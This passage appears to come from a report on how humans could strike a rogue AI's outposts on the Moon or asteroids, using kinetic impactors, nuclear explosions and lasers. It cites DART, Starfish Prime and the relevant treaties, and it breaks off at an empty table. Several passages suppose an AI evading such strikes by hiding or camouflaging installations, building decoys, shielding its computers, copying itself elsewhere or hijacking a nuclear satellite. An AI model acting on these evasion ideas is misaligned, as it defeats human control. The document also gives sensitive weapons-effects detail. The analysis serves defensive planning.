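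An attacker could use a handful of existing rockets to send tens of tonnes toward the Moon or a few tonnes toward the main asteroid belt. Hitting dozens of distant sites would require many more rockets or much bigger payloads.

### Refuelling in orbit

Starship burns most of its propellant reaching low Earth orbit and can't go much further without refuelling, so SpaceX plans to send up tankers. Elvis and colleagues cite a proposed system that could send 30 tonnes out of Earth orbit without refuelling and 90 tonnes with it.

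For a rough estimate, suppose a strike ship weighs 150 tonnes empty, carries 100 tonnes of cargo and has an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s. It would need about 320 tonnes of propellant to reach the Moon, 670 for the 15-month path to the belt and 1,090 for the 7.5-month path. If each tanker delivered 100 tonnes, the three trips would take four, seven and eleven tanker flights, plus extra to replace propellant that boiled away. The ship and its cargo, 250 tonnes in all, could then hit the target.

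Spacecraft have transferred small amounts of propellant in orbit for decades. The Soviet cargo craft Progress 1 refuelled a space station in February 1978, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). That transfer, and apparently China's 2025 refuelling in GEO, used propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, whereas Starship's methane and oxygen must be kept extremely cold. Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but by late July 2026 SpaceX had not tried to transfer propellant between ships.

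That was still true in mid-November, when SpaceX first caught a Starship returning from orbit. It was only the rocket's second flight to orbit (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Catches a Starship*). The company is aiming for 10,000 launches a year by 2030, but it hasn't yet shown that it can fly either part of the rocket again quickly (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*).

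Nobody knows how many tankers a real mission will take. *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) reports estimates for a crewed Moon landing that range from Musk's six or eight launches to as many as 22, from a member of NASA's safety panel. A strike should need fewer, since the ship wouldn't have to land gently or take off again. But until SpaceX has demonstrated refuelling, a plan to strike soon should rely on weapons that need only one launch.

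### Electric and nuclear propulsion

Electric engines use power from solar panels or a reactor to throw out propellant at about 30 km/s, roughly ten times as fast as storable chemical propellants. A delta-v of 10 km/s then takes only 0.4 tonnes of propellant for each tonne of spacecraft. The drawback is weak thrust:

thrust = 2 × efficiency × power / exhaust speed

A spacecraft with 10 kW of power per tonne and an efficiency of 60% gets 0.4 newtons of thrust per tonne, so it needs about 290 days to gain 10 km/s. At 2.7 astronomical units from the Sun, solar panels get only a seventh of the sunlight they get near the Earth. NASA's Dawn, which used ion engines, took almost four years to reach the asteroid Vesta, though it had to arrive slowly enough to enter orbit.

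Electric propulsion would be of little use in an urgent strike, and of no use in a strike on the Moon. It would be more useful for a weapon that had to launch outside a favorable launch window or follow a target that kept changing course.

A nuclear thermal rocket would shorten the flight more. It heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it at about 9 km/s with strong thrust. With the same ratio of starting to final mass as the 7.5-month chemical flight, it would have a delta-v of 18 km/s and could reach the middle of the belt in about three and a half months. A real vehicle would probably do worse because hydrogen needs such large, cold tanks. The United States tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground until the early 1970s, but nobody has flown one, so an attacker can't count on having one.

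### Comparison of the targets

These figures are for chemical rockets starting from a 550 km orbit. They are based on the simplified orbits above, except for the launch dates and energies for 2024 YR4, which come from Hibberd and Eubanks. The impact speed for that asteroid is an estimate based on their calculation that it would have hit the Moon at 13.5 km/s.

| Target and path | Delta-v | Flight time | Launch window | Speed at impact |
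|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, cheapest path | 3.05 km/s | 5 days | Almost daily from the ground, about every 10 days from orbit | 2.5 km/s |
| Moon, faster path | 3.14 km/s | 2.1 days | Same | 2.9 km/s |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | 3.1 to 3.5 km/s | Mostly under a year | Every 4 years, open for about a year | About 13 km/s |
| Asteroid on an Earth-like orbit, opposite side of the Sun | 3.65 km/s | 18 months | Whenever a weapon is ready | 3.3 km/s |
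| Middle of the main belt, cheapest path | 4.8 km/s | 15 months | Every 15 to 16 months | 4.8 km/s |
| Middle of the main belt, faster path | 6.2 km/s | 7.5 months | Every 15 to 16 months | 13.2 km/s |

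## Hitting a target with a fast spacecraft

A weapon that reaches the Moon or an asteroid at several kilometres a second doesn't need a warhead, because the collision itself does the damage. A spacecraft used this way is called a kinetic impactor. Since 2005 space agencies have hit a comet, the Moon and two asteroids with kinetic impactors. The most recent, NASA's DART, hit an asteroid 151 m across after steering itself for the last four hours. Nobody has tried the much harder task of hitting a particular machine on such a body.

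### What a collision does

An object moving at speed v carries ½v² of kinetic energy per kilogram. TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules per kilogram, so anything faster than 2.9 km/s carries more energy than its own weight in TNT. The table gives rough crater widths for a 600 kg craft.

| Impact speed | Energy per kilogram | Compared with TNT | Crater in lunar soil | Crater in solid rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
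| 2.5 km/s | 3.1 megajoules | 0.75 times | 19 m | 4 m |
| 6 km/s | 18 megajoules | 4.3 times | 25 m | 7 m |
| 10 km/s | 50 megajoules | 12 times | 30 m | 9 m |

The craft stops within a few metres and sends a shock wave into the ground. The shock crushes the material near the impact and throws loose fragments, called ejecta, upwards and outwards. In solid rock, the crater stops growing when the shock becomes too weak to break the rock. In loose soil, it stops when the material no longer moves fast enough to climb out against gravity, so the same impact makes a much wider crater on a small asteroid than on the Moon.

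Experiments with sand show how the width of a crater in loose ground depends on mass, speed and gravity. Scaled to match the crater that NASA's LCROSS mission made on the Moon, the rule is:

width = 27 m × (m/2,300)^0.28 × (v/2.5)^0.34 × (1.62/g)^0.17

Here m is the projectile's mass in kilograms, v its speed in km/s and g the target's surface gravity in m/s². The figures for lunar soil come from this formula, and those for rock from a similar one that uses the rock's strength. Either set of figures could be wrong by a factor of two.

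The comparison with TNT exaggerates the damage to anything the craft doesn't hit directly. On Earth, 2.6 tonnes of TNT would wreck houses 50 m away, mainly through the blast wave. A 600 kg craft at 6 km/s releases the same energy, but the Moon or an asteroid has no air to carry a blast. Nearby machinery is at risk from ejecta, fragments of the craft and ground movement.

### The record of impacts

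| Mission and date of impact | Projectile | Speed | Target | Guidance | Crater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Impact, July 4, 2005 | 370 kg craft | 10.3 km/s | Comet Tempel 1, about 6 km across | Steered itself for the last two hours | Roughly 50 to 200 m wide |
| LCROSS, October 9, 2009 | 2,300 kg rocket stage | 2.5 km/s | Cabeus, a crater near the Moon's south pole | Unguided for the last nine hours or more | 25 to 30 m wide |
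| Hayabusa2, April 5, 2019 | 2 kg copper projectile | 2 km/s | Asteroid Ryugu, about 900 m across | Fired from a few hundred metres away | 15 to 18 m wide |
| DART, September 26, 2022 | 579 kg craft | 6.1 km/s | Asteroid Dimorphos, 151 m across | Steered itself for the last four hours | Almost as wide as the asteroid |

The rule for loose ground predicts craters of about 105 m for Deep Impact, 17 m for Hayabusa2 and 145 m for DART. All three are close to what spacecraft later observed, even though Deep Impact's projectile carried nearly 5,000 times as much energy as Hayabusa2's. This suggests that small asteroids can behave like loose sand when hit, even when boulders cover the surface.

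Deep Impact was the first of these missions to steer its own projectile into the target. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), the onboard navigation system processed images, worked out the craft's path and calculated the corrections. Its target was large, however: a comet 6 km across. LCROSS needed less sophisticated guidance because the Moon's position and gravity are well known. A companion craft aimed the empty rocket stage at the floor of Cabeus crater, released it, and followed about four minutes behind to look for water in the plume.

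Japan's Hayabusa2 had already spent months at the asteroid Ryugu when it released a device that used explosives to fire a copper projectile at the surface. The shot had only about the energy of 1 kg of TNT, which shows how easily a rubble surface gives way. But a weapon arriving at full speed could not stop first to let its operators choose a spot.

### How DART picked out its target

NASA approved DART's preliminary design phase in June 2017 and its final design and construction in August 2018. The craft launched on November 24, 2021 and hit Dimorphos a little over five years after the first approval.

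Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so the craft had to find the smaller and dimmer of the two. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (Daly, Ernst and colleagues, 2023) describes how it did so with a single camera. The distances below are the times multiplied by the closing speed.

| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 61 days | 32 million km | The camera detected Didymos in several pictures added together |
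| 30 days | 16 million km | The camera began taking pictures every five hours, which people on the ground used for navigation |
| 4 hours 5 minutes | 90,000 km | The onboard software took over and steered towards Didymos |
| 73 minutes | 27,000 km | The software first detected Dimorphos |
| 50 minutes | 18,000 km | The craft began steering towards Dimorphos |
| 2.5 minutes | 930 km | The craft stopped manoeuvring to keep its last pictures sharp |

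NASA's DART spacecraft hit 25 m from the centre of the asteroid Dimorphos, whose shape nobody had seen beforehand. Daly and colleagues conclude that an attempt to intercept an asteroid less than a kilometre across does not require a scouting mission. Such a mission could add months or years to the time between the first evidence of a hostile outpost and the arrival of a weapon.

Autonomous guidance has also failed near a much easier target. In 2005 an unrelated NASA spacecraft, also called DART, was supposed to approach a cooperative satellite without human help, but it collided with the satellite after a series of faults.

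### Moving an asteroid or wrecking what is on it

NASA wanted DART to change the orbit of the asteroid Dimorphos, which circled Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact. Thomas, Moskovitz and Pravec found in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (2023) that the impact shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. The craft's momentum alone should have shortened it by about 7 minutes. Debris thrown back against the craft's direction of travel pushed the asteroid much harder than the craft did.

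Even so, the push was tiny. By the same three-to-one rule as for satellites, a 4.6% shorter period means the speed changed by 1.5%. Dimorphos moved at about 17 cm/s, so the change was roughly 2.7 mm/s. Over years, that could be enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth, but such a small jolt wouldn't damage machinery if the whole body moved together. A strike on an outpost has to damage the equipment itself, so a successful deflection test is little evidence of how well such a strike would work.

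The damage to the ground is more relevant, and the European spacecraft Hera photographed it after reaching the two asteroids in late 2026. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater that has flattened one side of Dimorphos. The asteroid used to keep the same face towards Didymos but now tumbles. Hundreds of boulders, ranging in size from a football to a washing machine, move around the pair.

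The other side of Dimorphos looks unaffected. The European Space Agency found that the boulder fields away from the crater look the same as before the impact (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*). This is the best evidence so far that equipment could survive on the far side of an asteroid as small as 151 m across after a weapon hit it. But the first detailed pictures show nothing smaller than about 3 m, and a boulder can stay in place through shaking that would snap a pipe or misalign an antenna. The Hera spacecraft should move closer in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside the asteroid.

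Hera must also measure the mass of Dimorphos, which scientists have only estimated. Its project scientist, Michael Küppers, said in Astronomy Now's *Hera closes in on the asteroid DART impacted* (2026) that something slightly heavier or faster than DART might have destroyed the asteroid. Planetary defenders want to avoid that because the fragments could still hit the Earth, but an attacker might welcome it, since breaking up the whole asteroid would remove the need to hit a particular building.

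An impact like DART's would work only on small asteroids. DART delivered about 2.5 joules for each kilogram of Dimorphos. The same craft would deliver about 0.07 joules per kilogram to an asteroid 500 m across of the same density. Matching DART's figure would take a 22-tonne spacecraft at 6 km/s, or one of about 5 tonnes at the 13 km/s of the faster flight to the main belt. Scattering the larger asteroid would take even more energy, because its stronger gravity would pull the pieces back together.

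### A 20 m installation on a 500 m asteroid

Suppose an attacker sends a 600 kg craft at 6 km/s towards an installation 20 m across on a 500 m asteroid. The craft has a camera like DART's.

The weapon must arrive when the installation's side of the asteroid is facing it. If the asteroid turns once every four hours, the installation spends about half its time on the wrong side. Shifting the arrival by two hours takes only about 17 m/s of delta-v if the craft makes the change a month ahead. The attacker also needs to know where on the asteroid the installation is, and a telescope on Earth would show the whole asteroid as a single dot. A scouting craft would help locate the installation, although DART hit its asteroid without one.

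The craft must also recognise the installation. In DART's last complete picture, taken from 11 km away, each pixel covered 5.5 cm. With the same camera, the installation would fill one pixel at 4,100 km, 11 minutes before impact, and would be four pixels wide at 1,000 km, with less than three minutes to go. Correcting a 200 m aiming error at that point would take a sideways speed of about 1.2 m/s, which small thrusters can easily supply. The weapon could also keep steering after the point where DART stopped, because it would not need to take sharp final pictures. Developing software that can tell a building from boulders and shadows in such a coarse image would be harder. A larger telescope would give the software more time by showing the installation clearly from farther away.

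A direct hit means landing within 10 m of the installation's centre. If the aim is equally uncertain in both sideways directions, with a standard deviation of s metres in each, the chance of a direct hit is:

1 − e^(−10²/(2s²))

| Standard deviation in each direction | Chance of a direct hit |
|---|---|
| 4.7 m | 90% |
| 10 m | 39% |
| 20 m | 12% |

A craft that missed by 25 m, the distance between DART's impact and the centre of Dimorphos, would hit outside the installation. But DART only had to hit the asteroid, not a particular spot on it, and one impact is too few to estimate s, the spread of the misses. An attacker who wanted 90% confidence of a hit with a single weapon would need to aim several times more accurately than DART had to.

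The damage would depend heavily on the ground. In solid rock the crater would be only about 7 m wide. A hit in the middle of the installation would destroy everything within a few metres and spray much of the rest with fragments, though sturdy equipment near the edge might work. If the craft struck 30 m away, most of the installation might survive with punctured panels and radiators.

On loose rubble, the crater could be about 120 m wide, so a hit 30 m from the installation would dig out the ground beneath it. The damage might be less severe than that width suggests, because most of the crater would form slowly, over roughly ten minutes. By the scaling rules for sand, the ground 10 m from the impact would fly up at 1 to 8 m/s, and the ground near the rim at around 0.1 m/s. Machines close to the impact would drift away, because the asteroid's gravity is too weak to hold them. Those near the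 rim might tip over or lose their cables without breaking apart, and robots could perhaps recover them.

Equipment on the opposite side of the asteroid and cargo craft orbiting it would probably survive in either case. Spare machines a few hundred metres away might survive too. The impact would change the asteroid's speed by less than a tenth of a millimetre per second.

On the Moon, ejecta would threaten a wider area because the pieces fall back to the surface. A rock thrown out at 30 m/s and 45 degrees hits the ground about 560 m away at the same speed. On the asteroid, a rock that fast would escape.

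### China's test on a smaller asteroid

China plans to crash a spacecraft into an asteroid as a test of asteroid defense. *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) describes simulations of a 580 kg craft hitting an asteroid about 30 m across at 9.3 km/s. An observer craft would arrive months earlier to study the target. Researchers told Sun that the difficulties include finding a faint object among dense star fields and quickly choosing an impact point on an irregular, rotating body.

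The mission has been delayed and its target has changed. SpaceNews reported in 2024 that the launch had moved from 2025 to 2027. In July 2026, Sun named asteroid 2015 XF261 as a possible target but said the project was still at the stage of simulations and feasibility studies. China in Space's *China's First Asteroid Deflection Test Mission to Begin in Late 2027* (2026) gives a firmer plan, with a launch in December 2027 and an impact in April 2029 on a different asteroid, 2016 WP8, which may be up to 40 m across. Ling's *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* (2026) puts the impact in 2029 or 2030.

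The Chinese team says the impact might "even break up" the asteroid's structure. This seems likely for a loose 30 m asteroid, which would receive about 740 joules per kilogram, nearly 300 times as much as Dimorphos did. Harrison Agrusa, a planetary scientist quoted by the University of Arizona, also expects a DART-like craft to fully disrupt a much smaller target. A hit would show that a spacecraft can find and strike a target not much larger than the installation in the example. A building on an asteroid would probably be harder to pick out, though, because it has rock behind it instead of black sky.

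### Targets that resist

These missions did not test whether a spacecraft could hit a target that dodged, hid, jammed it or shot back. An installation anchored to an asteroid can't dodge, but an AI could hide it. Covering its roof with local dust would make it hard to pick out in visible light, and a few decoys could draw the weapon to the wrong place. The attacker could use an infrared camera to look for warm radiators, but an AI that expected this could also build warm decoys.

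Jamming the radio link would have done little against DART in its last four hours, because its software needed no instructions from Earth. Blinding its only camera would have been more serious. If the camera had failed before the software detected Dimorphos, the craft would have kept heading for Didymos. No mission has tested an impactor against a target that interferes with its sensors or fires at it.

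It would also be difficult to tell whether a strike had worked. The plume from Deep Impact's collision hid the crater from its companion craft, and nobody photographed the crater until another spacecraft flew past in 2011. Telescopes measured the change in Dimorphos's orbit within weeks, but the first clear view of the damage took four years. An attacker would need an observer craft close behind the weapon, as LCROSS had, and perhaps another that arrived after the dust cleared. Without them, the attacker might send a second weapon at a site already disabled, or leave alone one that was repairing itself.

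## Nuclear explosions in space and on airless surfaces

A one-megaton nuclear explosion releases nearly 400,000 times as much energy as a 600 kg craft hitting an asteroid at 6 km/s, so it could wreck an outpost without a direct hit. An explosion in low Earth orbit could also disable almost all of humanity's own satellites there. One at the Moon or an asteroid would do very little harm to satellites near the Earth, because the most damaging effect depends on the Earth's magnetic field.

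### Why there is almost no blast

A nuclear explosion heats the weapon to more than a million degrees, hot enough to emit X-rays. Near the ground, the air absorbs those X-rays within a few metres (Snyder, Putney and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non-Military Satellites*). The heated air expands violently, creating the fireball and the shock wave that knocks down buildings. In a vacuum there is no air to absorb the X-rays, so they keep going until they hit something.

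The energy leaves in four forms:

- **X-rays** carry 70 to 80% of it.
- **Gamma rays** carry less than 1%. They penetrate deeply, but those from a one-megaton burst threaten satellites only within about 16 km.
- **Neutrons** also carry a small share, and threaten satellites within about 40 km.
- **Debris** from the vaporised weapon carries most of the rest as energy of motion. It is radioactive and goes on releasing fast electrons after the explosion.

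### How far the X-rays reach

The X-rays spread over a sphere that grows with distance, so the energy reaching each square metre is:

F = f × E / (4πr²)

E is the total energy of the explosion, f is the share released as X-rays and r is the distance in metres. Snyder and colleagues use a share of 70%, so a one-megaton explosion (4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules) delivers 2.3 × 10¹⁴/r² joules of X-rays per square metre.

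They also give three rough X-ray thresholds for the most vulnerable parts of a satellite. Above 0.4 joules per square metre, X-rays can upset or damage electronics directly. Above 4 joules per square metre, they can knock enough electrons out of metal surfaces to send damaging currents through the satellite. Above 400 joules per square metre, they can damage solar panels and other surfaces by heating them.

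| Distance from a one-megaton burst | X-ray energy per square metre | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 2.3 million joules | All three, the highest by 5,800 times |
| 100 km | 23,000 joules | All three, the highest by 58 times |
| 1,000 km | 230 joules | The lower two |
| 35,400 km (GEO, from a burst 400 km up) | 0.19 joules | None |
| 384,400 km (the Moon's distance) | 0.0016 joules | None |

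At 1,000 km, the X-rays deliver only as much energy as sunlight does in a sixth of a second. But they arrive within about a millionth of a second, and many of them stop in a very thin layer of the surface.

The Earth shields most satellites in LEO from this flash. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a burst 400 km up, however powerful, can expose only about 20% of the LEO region because the rest lies beyond the horizon. Satellites exposed above the lowest threshold may also survive. Petersen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit*, count a satellite as permanently disabled at 40 joules per square metre, which a one-megaton burst delivers up to about 2,400 km away. In their main simulation, the flash disables only 2.9% of satellites in LEO.

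### Starfish Prime

Most of the damage from a nuclear explosion in space comes after the detonation. The United States discovered this on July 9, 1962, when it detonated a 1.4-megaton device about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion filled part of the space around the Earth with fast electrons, and satellites passed through them repeatedly as they orbited.

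*Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack* (Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues, 2010) finds that at least eight satellites had damage definitely related to the test, including some launched as late as October. *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test* (Stassinopoulos, 2015) counts seven satellites lost within months, mostly because their solar cells deteriorated. The American satellites Transit 4B and TRAAC each lost 22% of their solar-cell current within about four weeks. They stopped transmitting 24 and 36 days after the explosion.

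The best-known casualty was Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic. It was launched a day after the explosion and received about 100 times the radiation its designers expected. One of its two command decoders began to fail in August, and the whole command system failed for good in February 1963. Laboratory tests traced the fault to transistors that the electrons had damaged.

The electrons from Starfish Prime had a mean lifetime of about 1.5 years. Those from a Soviet test in October 1962, farther from the magnetic equator, seem to have lasted only weeks or months.

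### How the Earth's magnetic field traps electrons

A magnetic field bends the path of an electron into a spiral around a field line. The field gets stronger towards the Earth's magnetic poles, and this turns the electron back at the point where the field strength reaches:

B / sin²α

An electron that starts at 30 degrees to the magnetic field line turns back where the field is four times as strong as at its starting point. If that point is below about 120 km, the air absorbs the electron. Otherwise it bounces between the hemispheres while drifting eastward. Within hours the electrons form a shell around the whole planet, which even satellites far from the explosion can fly through.

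Petersen and colleagues simulated a one-megaton burst 500 km above the South Atlantic and its effects on 13,306 satellites. They assumed each satellite had 2 mm of aluminium shielding and failed after absorbing 40,000 rad (400 joules per kilogram). The electrons and the initial flash together disabled 25% of the satellites within a day, 78% within three days and 98% within a week. Tripling the dose that satellites could tolerate delayed the losses, but they still reached 97% after 15 days.

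Commercial satellites may fail even sooner, since Snyder and colleagues say designers typically plan for doses well below 40,000 rad. But Conrad and colleagues warn that predictions of trapped radiation could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. A 10-kiloton burst releases a hundredth as many electrons, so Petersen and colleagues' results for a burst of that size show roughly what a hundredfold overestimate would mean. About 92% of satellites would still fail within a year at the lower tolerance, but only 19% at the higher one.

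The explosion's location also matters. In some places, a burst at the same height would create no lasting belt, because the electrons would drift into a region where the Earth's magnetic field is weak and enter the atmosphere. So a government couldn't assume that every burst in LEO would disable a whole constellation.

### Why the Moon and asteroids are different

The Moon has no global magnetic field, only weak patches in its crust, and no known asteroid has a field that could hold a radiation belt. Electrons from an explosion on either would escape at nearly the speed of light, travelling the width of the Moon in about a hundredth of a second, and spiral away along the Sun's weak magnetic field. This follows from well-understood physics but hasn't been tested, since nobody has set off a nuclear explosion that far from the Earth.

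Without a radiation belt, the explosion would damage only what its first flash or its debris could reach. X-rays from a one-megaton burst 10 km above the Moon would reach level ground up to about 190 km away. At that distance, a solar panel facing the burst would still receive about 6,700 joules per square metre, 17 times the threshold for heat damage. Hills, crater walls and the soil over buried rooms would block the X-rays, so the burst might destroy an outpost's power supply but leave its computers intact.

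Satellites near the Earth would hardly be affected, because they would receive about 0.0016 joules per square metre, 250 times less than the lowest damage threshold. Spacecraft around the Moon would be in far more danger, including any that people were using to watch the outpost.

### Explosions close to the ground

X-rays from a nuclear explosion just above bare rock vaporise the surface. The vapour shoots upwards and pushes the ground down, which sends a shock wave into the rock. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico reproduced this on a small scale by firing X-rays at targets. Jets of vapour from the surface threw the targets backwards like rockets, according to National Geographic's *Could a nuclear bomb’s x-rays save Earth from a killer asteroid?*

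How far the shock travels matters more for an outpost. *What Happened When Scientists Simulated Nuking an Asteroid* describes a 2026 simulation, led by Isaiah Santistevan of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, of a one-megaton explosion near an asteroid about 160 m across. A burst 10 m above the surface had fully damaged 78.1% of the asteroid after 68 milliseconds. Surprisingly, a burst 25 m up had damaged even more, 92.6%, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Simulated Nuking a 'City Killer' Asteroid. Here's What Happened*.

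The reason is that the higher burst shines on more of the surface. For a sphere 160 m across, simple geometry gives these figures:

| Height of burst | Share of X-rays that hit the asteroid | Share of its surface exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 27% | 6% |
| 25 m | 18% | 12% |

Even at 25 m, the X-rays deliver about 50,000 times as much energy to the asteroid as NASA's DART spacecraft delivered to Dimorphos, which is nearly the same size. "Damaged" in such simulations normally means that the rock has lost its strength, so damage to the rock doesn't prove that every machine on the surface would break. Still, a shock that cracks more than nine-tenths of an asteroid would threaten equipment on the far side that might well keep working after a DART-like impact.

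A larger asteroid would give the far side more protection. An asteroid 500 m across has about 30 times the volume of the simulated one, so the same energy would spread through much more rock. If the asteroid were a loose pile of rubble, gaps between the pieces would also weaken the shock.

A nuclear explosion needs much less accuracy than a collision. The 600 kg craft in the last section could miss a 20 m installation by 30 m and leave most of it working. A one-megaton burst 1 km away would deliver 230 million joules to each square metre facing it, more than half a million times the threshold for heat damage to a satellite. Any exposed equipment on that side of the asteroid would probably stop working, so the attacker would only need to know which side the outpost was on.

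### A crater on the Moon

Studies of asteroid 2024 YR4 give some idea of what a large release of energy would do to lunar ground. Researchers calculated the effects of a possible 2032 collision with the Moon before De Wit and colleagues ruled it out. A rocky asteroid 60 m across, hitting at 14.1 km/s, would release roughly 7 megatons. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) predicted a bright flash, a kilometre-scale pool of melted rock and a moonquake detectable across the whole Moon. The last section's rule for craters in loose ground gives a width of about 1.3 km.

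A nuclear explosion on the surface would dig a smaller crater than an impact of the same energy, because much of its energy escapes upwards. If a tenth of the energy from a one-megaton burst went into the ground, the same rule would give a crater about 400 m wide. That tenth is an assumption, and the width could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The explosion would destroy any surface building inside the crater. Farther out, ground shock and falling rock would damage equipment, even where the wall of an existing crater had shielded it from the X-rays.

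Some of the rock could also come near the Earth. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) gave a 1% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon and send at least a tenth of the escaping rock towards the Earth. The chance of any hit on the Moon was about 4%, so roughly a quarter of the possible impacts would have done this. A one-megaton surface burst would throw out much less rock than the asteroid, and a burst high above the ground would throw out very little.

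### What the treaties forbid

Two treaties restrict nuclear weapons in space. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put them in Earth orbit, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. Lawyers generally agree that it allows missiles that pass through space without entering orbit. A government might argue that a weapon flying straight to an outpost was not "stationed" in space either, but it could not argue this for a weapon kept in Earth orbit.

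The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in outer space, in the atmosphere and under water. The United States and Russia are parties, but China never joined. The US has long maintained that the treaty doesn't restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, though it is unclear whether a strike on a rogue AI would count as war.

A state can withdraw from the test ban on three months' notice and from the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. Waiting three months would seriously delay a strike on the Moon, which takes a few days to arrive, but would make little difference to a strike on the asteroid belt, which takes at least seven months on the chemical-rocket paths described earlier.

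Satisfying other governments might be harder than complying with the treaties, because they would have to believe that a nuclear weapon leaving the Earth was meant for the outpost and not for them. Garretson (2026) notes in *Resilience from Above* that even confirming that a satellite carries a nuclear weapon may be hard. In July 2026, MIT (2026) described one researcher's proposal for detecting such weapons.

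### The reports about Russia

The United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space, but vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban on them there. In *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, David (2026) reported on November 20 that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still believed the programme existed.

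Three days later, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Russia might soon launch such a weapon. Cook's *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (2026) summarises their account that, according to NATO intelligence, Russia plans to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called "Sputnik-S" before the end of the year. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) adds that several NATO countries had recently exchanged information about it.

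The Kremlin and Russia's embassy in Berlin both dismissed the reports, which the embassy called "unfounded" and part of a propaganda campaign, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). German officials would not confirm the reports, but a government spokesman said the government took them very seriously. The American and German accounts together are reasonable evidence that Russia has a programme. The evidence for a launch date is weaker, because it comes from intelligence that outsiders can't check.

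A weapon already in orbit would shorten the response time against an outpost in low Earth orbit to hours or less. It would also be dangerous if the rogue AI could break into its control system.

### The cost to humanity's own satellites

A nuclear explosion could disable a huge satellite constellation, which missiles can't do. The entire American stock of interceptors might destroy a few hundred satellites. The radiation belt created by the explosion would give each satellite the same dose however many there were, so it could disable a million as easily as 13,000, as long as their orbits crossed it.

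Electrons from a nuclear explosion in space would take time to disable satellites. In Petersen and colleagues' simulation, half the satellites still worked after almost two days, long enough for an AI to copy itself elsewhere or use any weapons it had. An AI that expected the attack could shield its computers. A centimetre of aluminium stops most of the electrons and weighs 27 kg per square metre. Solar panels are harder to protect because they must stay open to sunlight, so the satellites might survive with less and less power.

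People would lose most of their communications, weather and imaging satellites in LEO. Anyone aboard a space station would be in danger, and an electromagnetic pulse could damage electrical equipment across much of a continent. Petersen and colleagues expect about 19 collisions in the first year with so many dead satellites adrift, compared with one otherwise. Navigation satellites and those in GEO would probably survive, since Conrad and colleagues find that only explosions of around 10 megatons threaten them.

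Replacements would have to wait until the radiation faded, which could take months or years. Radio transmitters might clear the electrons faster by disturbing their paths, but this method is still experimental. Garretson estimates that it could cut the wait from 1.5 years to several months.

Garretson proposes that the United States build industry on the Moon and asteroids so that it could replace lost satellites from there. A rogue AI that already had factories there would have the same advantage. An explosion in LEO would leave those factories undamaged while destroying many of the satellites people needed to track them. A government would therefore have to be confident that the AI had no self-sufficient outpost farther out before it sacrificed LEO to attack the satellites there.

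## Lasers and microwave weapons at long range

A laser could disable a satellite without scattering fragments or filling low orbit with radiation, and its beam would reach the Moon in 1.3 seconds. However, every beam spreads as it travels. Lasers powerful enough to damage satellites in low Earth orbit already exist, but their beams would be weaker than sunlight at the Moon.

### Diffraction

Light is a wave, so even a perfect mirror can't focus it to a point. Waves from all parts of the mirror arrive in step at the centre of the spot and add up, while a little to one side they arrive out of step and cancel. The width of the bright spot between the places where they cancel is:

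spot width = 2.44 × λ × L / D

Here λ is the wavelength, L the distance to the target and D the width of the mirror. The table applies this formula to a 1 MW laser with a wavelength of 1 micrometre, just beyond visible red, and a 10 m mirror. The calculation treats the whole megawatt as spread evenly over the spot, although the centre would be almost four times brighter than the average.

| Target | Spot width | Average intensity per square metre | Compared with sunlight |
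|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite 500 km away | 12 cm | 85 MW | 63,000 times as strong |
| GEO | 9 m | 17 kW | 12 times as strong |
| Moon | 94 m | 145 W | About a tenth as strong |
| Asteroid 1 astronomical unit away | Over 36 km | 0.001 W | Less than a millionth as strong |

At the Moon, this beam wouldn't harm anything built to work in sunlight. Silicon solar panels would even turn some of it into electricity.

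The average intensity is about 0.21 × P × D² / (λ²L²), where P is the laser's power. Doubling the mirror's width or halving the distance therefore raises the intensity as much as quadrupling the power.

### What it takes to damage a satellite

Cameras are the easiest targets because their own lenses concentrate the beam. A lens 30 cm across that focuses light onto a spot a hundredth of a millimetre wide makes it about 900 million times more intense. The table gives rough powers for a ground laser firing at a satellite in LEO. The first three rows come from the Secure World Foundation, which takes its figure for dazzling from *The Physics of Space Security* (Wright, Grego and Gronlund, 2005). The last row comes from Forden's *Anti-satellite Weapons*.

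| Effect | Laser power | Energy fired in a minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
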